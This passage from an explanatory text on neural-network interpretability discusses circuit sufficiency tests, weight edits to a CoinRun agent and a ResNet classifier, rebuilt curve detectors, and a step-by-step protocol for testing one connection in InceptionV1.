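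### Keeping only the proposed connections

A stricter test of sufficiency removes everything except the proposed circuit. In *FlyHack* (October 2026), Dhawan ran this test on the fruit-fly motion model, after measuring the effect of removing each of its 604 classes of connection. The model is not an image classifier, so these results are not direct evidence about InceptionV1.

Dhawan tested sets of connections on eight clips of moving stripes. A set passed if it reproduced the full model's response to at least six clips. A response counted as reproduced if its direction of motion was within 45 degrees of the full model's, its strength was between half and twice the original, and overall activity stayed within bounds.

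The top-ranked connections did not form a small circuit when all other connections were set to zero. When connections were ranked by the measured effect of removing each one alone, a median of 320 of the 604 had to be kept to pass the test. A search that added the most helpful connection at each step found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models tested.

Ranking connections by the effect of removing each one alone misses how they depend on each other. Suppose a signal passes through one connection and then through either of two parallel ones. Removing the first connection stops the signal, so it ranks high. Removing either parallel connection alone does nothing, because the signal still passes through the other, so both rank low. A circuit made only of high-ranking connections would leave out both and carry no signal.

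In another version of the search, Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average over the same clip. Small sets passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, so the other 13 could not have computed the direction from the clip.

The averages still contained information about the answer. Suppose a connection's average signal is 3 on clips that move right and 1 on clips that move left. If we replace the signal with its average on the clip being tested, the output still receives a 3 or a 1, which is enough to distinguish the directions without any working circuit. An average over a separate, balanced set of clips would be 2 in both cases. The same mistake is possible with photographs. If we test a car circuit on cars and replace all other neurons with their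 averages on cars, those averages still contain evidence of a car.

Dhawan also found that the measure of success can accept bad circuits. An earlier score required the response to exceed 80% of the original but set no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but some of the resulting circuits produced responses more than 1,000 times too strong. On the eight-clip test, these sets reproduced at most two clips. Żukowska and colleagues recommend judging a circuit by a different measure from the one used to select its connections.

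Even a careful result may apply to only one trained network. Dhawan silenced the fly model's main motion-detecting cells in 50 versions of the model, all with the same wiring plan and trained on the same task. Forty versions then reproduced two clips or fewer, but two versions still passed. Dhawan had predicted in writing that all 50 would fail, so the exceptions are hard to dismiss.

### Editing weights and predicting the result

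The best measurements of an edit's effect come from a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles such as buzzsaws. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a feature in the network that responds to buzzsaws, and predicted that removing its outgoing connections would make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Synthesized images came out as indistinct clouds of color in this network, so they labeled the feature using examples from the game instead.

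The feature was a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. The researchers multiplied the kernels of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2},$$

which removes whatever part of the activity points along $v$ before the kernels act on it. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$, activity of $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. The direction was close to a single neuron, so the edit was nearly the same as setting all of that neuron's outgoing kernels to zero.

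They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failed because of a buzzsaw | Failed because of a left-moving enemy | Failed because of a right-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

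The buzzsaw edit had the predicted effect and almost no other, which is good evidence that the connections carried information about buzzsaws. The edit for left-moving enemies was a little less precise, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The rise in failure rate from 0.37% to 12.76% is not enough to show this by itself. When buzzsaws are invisible, the agent has no information about them, so 32.20% is roughly the failure rate for complete blindness. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase from 0.37% to 32.20%. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways to detect buzzsaws. Further edits could not produce more than about 50% of the increase without harming the agent's other abilities.

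Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited an image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish ten categories. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity just before the final layer and visualized its features, one of which produced images with the texture of a golf ball. To suppress a feature, he scaled down the final layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|),$$

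where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to category $i$, $c_j$ is how much the neuron takes part in the feature, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a neuron with $c_j = 1$ loses half its weight and one with $c_j = 0.2$ loses a tenth.

Suppressing the main "church" feature lowered accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other categories. Accuracy stayed steady as $\alpha$ increased, then dropped sharply past a threshold. Someone who tried only a weak edit could have wrongly concluded that the feature didn't matter.

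A feature can be active on photographs of an object even when the network doesn't need that feature to recognize the object. For example, a feature for towers was active on photographs of both churches and gas pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped. Suppressing it reduced accuracy for gas pumps but barely changed accuracy for churches, which was surprising given the feature's label. The network can probably also recognize churches from other features, such as stained glass.

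These edits change only the last layer, so they test connections to the output. They are also less selective than the formula may suggest, because scaling a neuron's weights affects every feature that uses the neuron, while Hilton and colleagues' method removes only one direction. Two other editing methods suppressed categories about as well, so the drop in accuracy is not strong evidence that the autoencoder found the network's own units.

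### Rebuilding the curve circuit

The researchers wrote a small Python program that fills in the weights of an empty network to create curve detectors. It builds them up from simple edge detectors, following the design the researchers had read from InceptionV1's weights. According to Olah's slides, this produced hundreds of neurons over five layers.

*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves. Their responses are similar across a range of sizes and angles. To write the neurons by hand, a researcher has to choose a value for every weight, including the inhibitory ones that a short description tends to leave out. If the account of the circuit had an important gap, the hand-written neurons would probably also have fired for straight lines or for curves at the wrong angle.

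The hand-written detectors are less robust to changes in color and texture than the natural ones, though, so some of the weights missing from the simple account probably handle these changes. Similar responses also don't prove that the two networks compute them in the same way.

Replacing the natural curve detectors in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones would combine the rebuilding with an intervention. If the circle and spiral detectors downstream still worked on photographs, the simple account would cover what those neurons depend on from the curve detectors. If these downstream detectors failed on colorful or textured photographs, the failures would help identify what the account leaves out.

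### A protocol for one connection

A researcher could test the claim that a wheel detector in module 4b excites the car neuron in module 4c when wheels are at the bottom of the car neuron's window, and inhibits it when they are at the top.

1. **Write down the prediction.** It should include a sign, a position, a kind of image and a rough size, such as "removing the wheel detector lowers the car neuron's activation by at least a fifth on most photographs of cars seen from the side". It should also include a result that would count against the claim.

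2. **Choose the images before measuring anything.** Include cars with visible wheels, cars with hidden wheels, bicycles, and scenes with neither cars nor wheels. Use different images from those that suggested the connection, and include some that activate the car neuron only moderately.

3. **Remove the wheel detector and record the car neuron.** Measure its value before and after ReLU, at the positions where the wheels are. Try zero, an average from separate images of many categories, and activity from the same photograph with the wheels painted out. If the three results differ, report all of them, with the question that each one answers.

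4. **Compare with other neurons.** Remove upstream neurons from the same layer that are about as active on these photographs and have kernels of similar size, but have labels unrelated to wheels. If their effects on the car neuron depend on the wheels just as much, the label "wheel detector" isn't adding anything.

5. **Turn the kernel upside down.** In the simplified car neuron with a window kernel of $(1, 0, -1)$ and a wheel kernel of $(-1, 0, 1)$, windows above wheels give 2, and windows and wheels both at the top give 0. With the wheel kernel reversed, the results should swap to 0 and 2. A neuron that merely adds up car parts would not behave this way. In InceptionV1, the researcher can subtract the original kernel's contribution from the car neuron's input and add the reversed one. Because the kernel is only an approximation, it's worth checking first that subtracting it has nearly the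 same effect as removing the wheel detector.

6. **Look for substitutes.** Remove the other neurons that respond to wheels, first separately and then together with the wheel detector. Compare the total effect with what happens when the wheels are painted out of the photograph. If painting them out lowers the car neuron's activation by 10 and removing all the known wheel detectors lowers it by 4, most of the effect of the wheels reaches the car neuron some other way.

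7. **Test whether the proposed inputs are enough.** Keep only the connections in the diagram, and replace the rest with averages from separate images. The car neuron's activation should be neither much lower nor much higher than before, on photographs with and without cars. If the diagram goes back to the pixels, check that it contains an unbroken path from them.

8. **Repeat the test on another network.** Train a second InceptionV1 from a different random starting point, and look for a wheel detector and a car neuron there. If the second network detects cars in another way, the claim may still be true of the first network, but it isn't a general fact about how InceptionV1 learns to recognize cars.
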